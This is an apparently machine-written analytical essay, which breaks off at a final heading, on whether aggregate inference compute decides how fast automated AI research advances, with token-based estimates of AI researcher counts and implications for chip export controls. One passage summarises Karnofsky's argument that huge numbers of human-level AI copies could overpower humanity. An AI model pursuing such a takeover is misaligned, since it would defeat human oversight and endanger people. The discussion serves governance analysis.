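# Aggregate Inference Compute and Automated AI Research

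## The claim and the background it needs

Companies build and run modern AI models on specialised chips, whose computing power is called compute. For years, arguments about compute mostly concerned the largest training run, the single biggest computation a company or country could carry out to produce a new model. A different claim has gained ground as AI systems have started to do AI research themselves. If a model can do a researcher's job, then more chips mean more researchers, and the pace of progress may depend less on who can carry out the biggest training run and more on who has the most compute for running many AI researchers at once. This matters for export controls, by which the United States limits the AI chips that China can buy, because a rule meant to prevent one enormous training run may differ from a rule meant to limit the total number of chips.

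### What the chips do

An AI chip multiplies and adds large tables of numbers quickly and in parallel. A language model consists of such tables, which hold billions of numbers called parameters. In training, the chips repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, and slightly adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Thousands of chips work on the same model and have to keep exchanging results. Training one of the most capable models of its day can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Training compute is the computation used to train a model.

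Running a trained model is called inference, and the compute it uses is inference compute. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters. The chips process a question or task and produce the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and separate copies can work without waiting for one another. The same chips can generate a recipe for a customer or debug code for a laboratory.

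Experiment compute is used for trial runs. A researcher with an idea for a better training method tests it on small models and extrapolates from the results before using it in a run that occupies thousands of chips for months. A trial may involve training a small model, or running an existing model thousands of times and scoring its answers. Experiment compute is therefore defined by its purpose, not by the kind of arithmetic involved.

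Largely the same chips can be used for training, experiments and inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers. In their made-up example, research that raises AI capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without such a policy and 20 per cent with it. The plan would make little sense if research chips were useless for anything else. A real case, on a smaller scale, occurred in August 2026, when OpenAI confined work on Astra, then its newest model, to more secure computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week in the workloads the company analysed, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Those chips moved from one training or experiment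 job to another, though, so the episode is weaker evidence about moving them from training to inference. Some chips suit one use better than another, as a later section discusses.

How companies divide their compute is only partly public. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. But "research and development" can include training runs, experiments and models doing research, and the claim depends on how compute is split among these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this split.

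### Counting compute

Total compute means all the AI chip capacity an actor can use at a given time, for any purpose and in any location. Rented chips count toward the total of the company using them, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have done much of their work on chips owned by Microsoft, Amazon and others.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use in 2024. US export rules measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the more exact figure of 15,800, so one H100-equivalent is 15,800 TPP of capacity on any type of chip.

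A chip with a TPP of 4,000 counts as about 0.25 H100-equivalents (4,000 divided by 15,800), so 10,000 of these chips come to about 2,500 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so 1,000 B200s come to the same total. Dean put the world's stock at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and forecast 100 million by the end of 2027. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million on compute in 2023 to nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

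TPP measures how fast a chip calculates. It leaves out memory bandwidth, or how fast the chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast a model produces text. Dean considers processing performance a strong proxy for inference compute but switches to memory bandwidth when he works out how many AI researchers a company could run.

### How far automation has gone

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do most or all of the work that human researchers used to do. By that definition, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had automated its research by September 2026, when both published figures on their progress.

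Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), along with Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human taking part. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March. Leading means roughly that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

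To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, so Claude models were grading Claude's own role. Anthropic calls the metrics prototypes and says they still lack independent verification. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year may also partly reflect where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls, since a modest change in working habits could move many tasks across it at once.

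OpenAI measured working time instead. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

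The 3.1 shouldn't be read as a workforce three times the size of the human one, because an agent that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done what a person does in eight hours. OpenAI also reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, but they still expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years. A later section discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tries to estimate how much the automation so far has sped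 up research.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea behind the claim is older than any of these systems. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it for a while, so whoever has trained a model can turn the same chips to running a great many copies. A well-known statement of this is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2022. He borrowed his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy at human level needs 10^14 operations per second. Then

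10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time,

and since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, that makes some 300 million years of work, or several hundred million copies running for a year each.

Those inputs were assumptions about a system arriving around 2036, and Karnofsky described the underlying estimates as a bounding exercise. They are now only of historical interest and are not a count of what today's chips can run. He also had a different purpose, which was to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity through sheer numbers. But in the essay, the copies already research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware could run still more of them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the argument starts from all the computer hardware in the world instead of the compute of one training run, and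 concerns what happens if that hardware can run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines. The present claim also starts from the total stock of hardware.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument goes:

1. AI systems will do most or all of AI research.
2. How many researcher copies an actor can run (a researcher copy is one running instance of a model doing research work), and how fast they work, depends on its compute.
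3. More copies, or faster ones, mean faster progress.
4. No other input runs short first.
5. So total compute, and not the size of the largest training run, decides the pace of progress.
6. So controls on chips should aim at the total quantity an actor can get.

The first premise is a forecast that starts from the figures above. The second depends on software as well as hardware, because an actor that halves the compute each copy needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues build their scenario on this. In it, AI researchers find improvements that let the existing chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find further improvements, without any new chips. They think the compute of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems do.

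The paper supports its third premise with a thought experiment. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, which suggests that more and faster researchers would speed it up. The paper also acknowledges that extra researchers might duplicate one another's efforts or be unable to divide the most valuable work among themselves, and that the easy discoveries might run out.

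The claim depends heavily on premise 4, because several things could limit research. Experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and adding researchers does not shorten a three-month training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which The Decoder summarises, sketches three scenarios, two of which differ on this premise. In one, people keep control of the direction of research and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, but human steps slow progress. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In another, which comes close to the claim, AI develops its own successors and only compute limits the pace.

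Step 5 needs another premise besides the four before it, because a bigger training run may yield a better model, making every copy a better researcher. If the gain in quality is large enough, the largest run still determines the pace, even if copies do all the work. Step 6 also needs the practical premise that governments can count and restrict chips. Anthropic is optimistic about counting them. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), though it was discussing a coordinated slowdown, not export controls.

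### Two forms of the claim

This argument has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the compute used to run researcher copies determines the pace of progress. In the weak form, total compute determines the pace, however the actor divides that compute among researcher copies, experiments, training and other uses.

The difference between the strong and weak forms matters for premise 4. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as a process of trying ideas. Researchers come up with the ideas and write the code, and compute runs the tests, so neither is much use without the other. If an actor has plenty of researcher copies but too little compute to test what they propose, the strong form is false, because more copies would only add to the backlog of untested ideas. The weak form still holds, because experiment compute is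 part of total compute and more chips would help. The weak form fails only if the scarce input is something that chips can't supply, such as data, human judgement or time.

Dean forecast that at the end of 2027 the leading AI company would spend only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute on running its AI researchers, compared with 35 per cent on their experiments and 20 per cent on generating training data. On the strong form of the claim, the pace of progress would depend on the smallest of these shares.

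Or suppose two companies have equally good models. The first has 100,000 H100-equivalents, all linked together at one site, and uses half of them to run researcher copies. The second has 300,000, spread over ten sites of 30,000 each, and uses 30,000 to run researcher copies and the rest to serve customers. If the largest training run decides which company leads, and a run has to fit on one site, the first company is ahead. The strong form also puts the first company ahead, because it uses 50,000 H100-equivalents for researcher copies and the second uses only 30,000. The weak form puts the second company ahead, because it could switch the chips serving customers to research whenever it chose.

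## How compute becomes a number of AI researchers

Language models do all their work by producing tokens. That includes the reasoning before an answer and the commands with which an agent runs programs. The usual way to turn compute into a number of researchers is therefore to divide the text that the chips can produce by the text that a researcher's work takes:

workforce = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

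A researcher-day is what one human researcher gets done in eight hours. If a company's chips generate a billion tokens a day and a researcher-day takes a million tokens, the company has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers.

Chan and colleagues do this sum for OpenAI in the supplement to their paper. They put its capacity at about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens a day and a researcher-day at about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens, so

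10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. They allow the tokens per researcher-day to be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their range doesn't allow for any error in the 10^13. For comparison, the leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

### Where the two numbers come from

The 10^13 figure comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla's estimate of OpenAI's daily token output in October 2025, published in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. They estimated it in two ways, the first of which starts from OpenAI's hardware. They inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips doing inference reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their top speed, so the 480,000 provide about 10^25 operations a day. Producing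 a token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. They guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

They also worked from customer use, and estimated that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding 25% for software developers' use brings it to 20 trillion. Their final figure, a mixture of the two estimates, has a median of 19 trillion.

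Most of these tokens went to customers, so 20 million is the number of AI researchers OpenAI could run if it stopped serving customers. That figure fits the weak form of the claim but not the strong one. If OpenAI ran AI researchers on only 6 per cent of its chips, in line with Dean's forecast for 2027, the same calculation would give about 2.7 million.

The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Wijk and colleagues compared models with human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, the models produced that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. But an eight-hour run isn't equivalent to a task that takes a person eight hours, because the model may get much less done than the person, or more, and may spend part of the run waiting for an experiment to finish. RE-Bench also predates today's agents by well over a year.

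Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a worker's day in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing the daily token total by that figure gives 80 million workers, but a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5. The second uses software tasks from the evaluator METR, where GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues borrowed the method and used roughly the same token total, so their similar answer isn't independent confirmation.

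Karnofsky's essay relies on a comparison with the human brain. If each AI worker needs as many operations as a brain, and a brain performs 10^15 a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. Token counts at least come from models doing real tasks, whereas nobody knows how many operations a brain performs or whether an AI system needs as many.

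### The same sum with 2026 agents

Agents now process far more text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives examples from two large companies. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens at Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 prices. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Most of those would have been input, such as code the model had to read. If there were 25 input tokens for every output token, employees averaged about 1 million output tokens each per day.

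| Basis for a researcher-day | Tokens | Workforce at 10^13 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 42 million |
| RE-Bench runs | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Average Meta employee, 2026 | 1 million | 10 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 1.3 to 12.5 million |
| Apple's spending limit, 2026 | 5 million | 2 million |

The Apple and Meta figures are tokens per employee, but an employee who directs several agents all day may get more than one day's work out of them. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff allow a crude correction. The median researcher there uses more than $600 of inference a day, and the staff get 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If $600 buys about 10 million output tokens, as it would at the Apple engineers' rate, an agent-workday takes about 3 million tokens and the workforce is about 3 million. This estimate mixes a median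 with an average and one company's prices with another's, so it could easily be off by a factor of a few.

The numerator, 19 trillion tokens a day, is also out of date because it describes OpenAI in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI has kept pace, its daily total would now be about 65 trillion tokens. At 3 to 5 million tokens per researcher-day, that is equivalent to 13 to 22 million researchers. This is close to the original figure of 20 million only because two large corrections roughly cancel.

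A more serious problem is that longer texts take more compute to process. Epoch AI modelled how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for each 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million with 128,000. A research agent working through a large codebase and the logs of old experiments has inputs much nearer the long end of this range than someone asking ChatGPT a simple question. A token count based on chat traffic could therefore overstate the research workforce several times over, and in the worst case by a factor of about 40.

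### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

About 2.6 million copies of the AI, running around the clock, would do the work of the 20 million researchers. At 45 tokens a second, each copy produces 3.9 million tokens in 24 hours, which is nearly eight days' work at 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The owner can also run fewer copies faster or more copies slower, because of the way chips use their memory.

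When a copy receives a task, the chips first process the whole input at once. For every token, they save intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Then they write the output one token at a time. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's parameters, or weights, from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processors, along with the cache for the text so far. This fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

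Chips can fetch less data per token by generating the next token for many texts at once, in a batch. They then read the weights once for the whole batch, though each text still needs its own cache.

Epoch AI calculated this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which together can read 576 terabytes a second. The model's trillion weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes, and reading them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The cache for a text of 8,500 tokens is only about 0.27 gigabytes, so reading it takes less than a thousandth as long. On these ideal figures, a single copy would generate about 1,150 tokens a second. If 870 copies shared the rack, each would still generate about 770 tokens a second, for a total of about 670,000.

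Past roughly 870 copies, the chips' arithmetic speed limits total output, partly because the chips must also process each copy's input. Adding more copies then doesn't increase the total number of tokens written per second. With 8,700 copies, each would write about 77 tokens a second.

Real racks fall short of their theoretical performance. To match its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, Epoch AI had to assume that the chips achieve 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth and 65 per cent of their arithmetic speed, and lose 5 milliseconds on every step. This delay hardly matters for slow copies, but it stops any copy from exceeding 200 steps a second. One way around this limit is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single step. With good software, this can roughly triple the output of the writing stage.

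Dean's April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives an extreme example of the choice an owner could make. It assumes a specialized inference chip in 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory, readable at 720 terabytes per second. Each chip counts as 100 H100-equivalents. The assumed model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. After the weights and 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for caches. At 20,000 tokens per text, that is enough for 440 texts, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. At each step a chip reads the weights and all the caches, and its speed is

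720 ÷ (5 + 11) = 45 tokens a second for each copy.

To run copies as fast as is practical, the company spreads each model over ten chips, which can together read 7,200 terabytes a second, and gives it only ten texts at a time. Each step then reads about 5.3 terabytes, nearly all of it weights:

7,200 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 1,350 tokens a second for each copy.

A thousand chips make 100 such groups and run 1,000 copies in total. Each copy is 30 times faster than in the slow arrangement, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output drops from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the slow arrangement does the work of 3.4 million researchers and the fast one does the work of about 230,000.

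A more moderate choice of speed reduces total output much less. For early 2027, Dean expects the leading company to have 4,000 of these chips running 300,000 copies of AI researchers at 230 tokens a second each. That comes to 69 million tokens a second, compared with 79 million if every chip ran as many slow copies as it could hold. The company gives up about an eighth of its output for copies that are five times faster. Whether the extra speed is worth the lost output depends on how well research divides among many workers, which a later section discusses.

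The fast extreme looks doubtful because it requires a step every 0.74 milliseconds, and Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Nvidia's current racks lose 5 milliseconds per step, so even with speculative decoding they would fall well short of 1,350 tokens a second. The slow extreme, at 22 milliseconds per step, is much more plausible.

The quantity of hardware has grown faster than Dean forecast. He expected the world's total to grow 2.25-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025 alone. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year, while Dean had expected 3.4-fold for the leading company. Capacity for running agents may be growing faster still. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it grew 4.6-fold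 over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for processing capacity. Dean's forecast of the quantity of hardware was therefore, if anything, too low, though this doesn't show that his assumptions about the 2027 chip or the size of the model were right.

### What if expert work takes more inference?

The estimate of 20 million also depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The philosopher Toby Ord had already given a reason to doubt this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

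A developer can improve a model's results by training it more or by letting it use more inference on each task. Training happens once, but the extra inference is needed for every task. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) starts from the number of copies that a model's training chips can run, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts in the "millions". If the model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run one hundredth as many copies. Ord notes that one could equally keep the number of copies the same and say that each works 100 times more slowly. Either way, the chips do one hundredth as much work per day.

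If each AI researcher needed 100 times as much compute, Chan and colleagues' estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000. A factor of 100 is plausible, since Forethought's essay mentions a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. With 100 times the inference, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000, which fits Ord's suggestion that the first human-level systems might cost more than people for a while. That price might deter an ordinary employer, but an AI company racing its competitors might well pay it.

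But not every task has to use the extra inference. Ord points out that users can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. Suppose a tenth of research tasks need 100 times the inference and the rest need no more than now. Average use then rises about 11-fold, and the 20 million falls to 1.8 million. Nobody has published figures on the real mix.

If Ord is right, chips become more important relative to the model. A government that stole the weights of an expert-level model would still have to pay for all the inference, and if it had few chips, it could run only a few automated researchers.

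### How fast the cost falls

However, the cost of running AI is falling rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

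A direct reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), gives a lower figure of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It also reports that o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Developers have trained models to reason more briefly, trained small models on the reasoning of large ones (distillation), and found ways to produce each token with less computation.

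If prices fall 13-fold a year, a hundredfold cost is offset in about 22 months, and at 5-fold it takes nearly three years. But part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, neither of which lets an existing chip run more copies. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, tried to remove both effects and estimated the remaining improvement at 3- to 10-fold a year. At threefold, offsetting a factor of 100 takes more than four years, which is a long time for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

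The trend may also be weaker for research than for exams. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, not research projects that last for weeks. The pace varies even among mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Epoch AI concedes in its reply to Ord that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below some size may be unable to act as capable agents.

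Ord's argument and the falling costs are compatible because they apply at different times. *The Price of Progress* found that reaching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, while running frontier models has become more expensive. The first expert-level AI researcher will be a frontier model and may well be expensive to run, but the same ability will probably cost far less a year or two later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute, so the AI population grows 25-fold a year. At that rate, 200,000 researchers would become 5 million within a year. A rival with a tenth of the chips would go from 20,000 to 500,000 over the same year if it shared in the same improvements.

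All these calculations count every researcher-day as equally good. Epoch AI applied its figure of 7 million only to tasks that AI systems could already do, and warned that OpenAI couldn't replace 7 million employees. If no copy of a model can choose a good research question, running a million copies doesn't supply that skill. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

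## What the largest training run still decides

Kasparov's opponents outnumbered him, but none of them played as well as he did. AI research could turn out the same way. Whoever trains the best model would have the best researchers, and a rival with more chips would only run more copies of a worse model, so step 5 of the argument would fail.

### How far inference can replace training

A weaker model can partly catch up with a stronger one by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to measure how much of the gap this can close. The analysis came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would achieve little if more inference could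 make a model trained below the limit as capable as one trained above it.

The data are scores and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields) and a test of reasoning over long texts. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, then by how many tokens they used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use. Extra tokens helped less and less, and past some point not at all.

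Models trained with 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla's text gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match these counts.) But a smaller model uses less compute per token. By a rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, a developer with ten times the training compute makes the model about three times larger. If that holds here, the weaker models needed only four or five times as much inference compute, and a determined rival might well be willing to use that much.

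OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, because the company released them on the same day and they use similar amounts of compute per token (3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters). The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In general, the larger model made better use of extra tokens on the harder tests, which weakens the case for doing research with many copies of a weak model. Each gain was measured between just two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the fivefold figure is rough.

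The broader analysis also has weaknesses. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, so better training methods may explain part of their lead. Most of the tests have answers that are easy to check, unlike most research questions. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a person or program picks the best, even though this is the nearest equivalent to a large team of weak researchers.

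Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates of how far repeated sampling can make up for less training compute. When answers are easy to check, it can make up for as much as a thousandfold shortfall, but this requires a million times more inference compute. When answers are hard to check, it can make up for only a tenfold shortfall, using about 28 times the inference compute.

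A million copies of a weak model can match a strong one, but mainly on problems where a quick test can pick out the one good answer in a million. AI research includes some problems like this, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. It also includes questions that take a large experiment to answer, such as whether a new training method will still work on a much larger model.

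### Why a training run needs its chips together

In a training run, the chips have to combine their adjustments to the model before each new step. A slow link can hold up thousands of chips, so developers want all the chips on one site, with very fast connections and enough electricity to run them.

Researcher copies can work on many separate sites. The Forethought essay notes that spreading inference out like this avoids the need for a huge power supply at any of them, and makes it harder for governments to keep track of frontier AI by watching the largest data centres. (A later section covers how export rules treat data centres that are linked together.)

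This physical difference makes the rival view distinct from the weak form of the claim. An actor could own plenty of chips in total and still have no site that could train a frontier model.

### Training that consists mostly of running the model

The difference is smaller later in training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Developers then improve it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference.

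Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Rollouts took 49 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent when the model reasoned for longer. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens take up to 70 per cent of computing resources, and predicts that the share will grow as models train on longer tasks. Memory bandwidth is the main limit on rollouts, as it is on researcher copies.

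Rollouts can also come from distant computers. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model, inference machines scattered around the world generated the rollouts, using about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the model did. The updating chips were rarely idle, because the next batch of rollouts had usually arrived by the time they needed it. The model improved on the mathematics and coding problems in its training, but the developers found it hard to get large gains beyond them. The experiment is better evidence that scattered chips can generate rollouts than that they can produce a frontier model.

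A developer with many small sites could run reinforcement learning rollouts at those sites and keep its best-connected site for pre-training and updates. The larger the share of training that is reinforcement learning, the less the largest site matters compared with total compute.

Reinforcement learning may take a lot of compute to improve a model, though. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Ord expects that they will soon have to get most further gains by letting models reason for longer on each task, which would again increase the need for inference compute. Epoch AI objects that his ratio is based on limited data.

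The Forethought essay describes a more radical possibility, in which inference drives training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began with a network that judged positions without searching ahead. The program searched through thousands of possible moves, calling the network at each step, and so played much better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search, and with search it was far stronger than any human.

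If a similar cycle worked for language models, chips running today's model would produce its successor, and each round might be much faster than a new pre-training run. Ord thinks the cycle might also stall early or take years of engineering. Go is better suited to it because every game ends with a clear winner, while research projects usually have no such clear result.

### How much to spend on each

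A developer can also use extra training to reduce the compute it needs for inference. In Epoch AI's example, a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times more training lets the company get the same performance from a tenth of the inference, its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP (1 + 100) to 20 (10 + 10).

More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^b lets the company divide inference compute by 10^a. If it spends T on training and I on inference, a small step in that direction adds an amount proportional to b × T and saves an amount proportional to a × I. The total is lowest where the two are equal, so

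share of compute for training = a ÷ (a + b).

If a = b, the company should split its compute evenly between training and inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100 (b = 1, a = 2), it should put two-thirds of its compute into training. Ruiloba Portilla's result for GPQA Diamond implies a training share of about 54 per cent if inference is counted in tokens, and about 40 per cent after the correction for tokens that take less compute. One use would be ten times larger than the other only if a and b differed by a factor of ten.

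If the best split of compute between training and running copies is roughly even, an actor with ten times the total compute should also train with about ten times as much. The size of its training run then follows from its total compute. This is awkward for the rival view, because the weak form of the claim can be true even if model quality matters enormously. The strong form of the claim is harder to defend, since an actor that used all its compute to run copies would be running a needlessly poor model.

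Epoch AI's calculation assumes that a developer can shift compute freely between training and inference, which isn't true if no site is large enough for the training run. The known ways of reducing inference compute may also run out, and the analysis dates from when OpenAI produced about 100 billion tokens a day, about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for October 2025. Still, developers do seem to accept less efficient training in return for models that take less compute to run. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are shrinking by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

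Epoch AI studied three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three.

### Getting a strong model without training it

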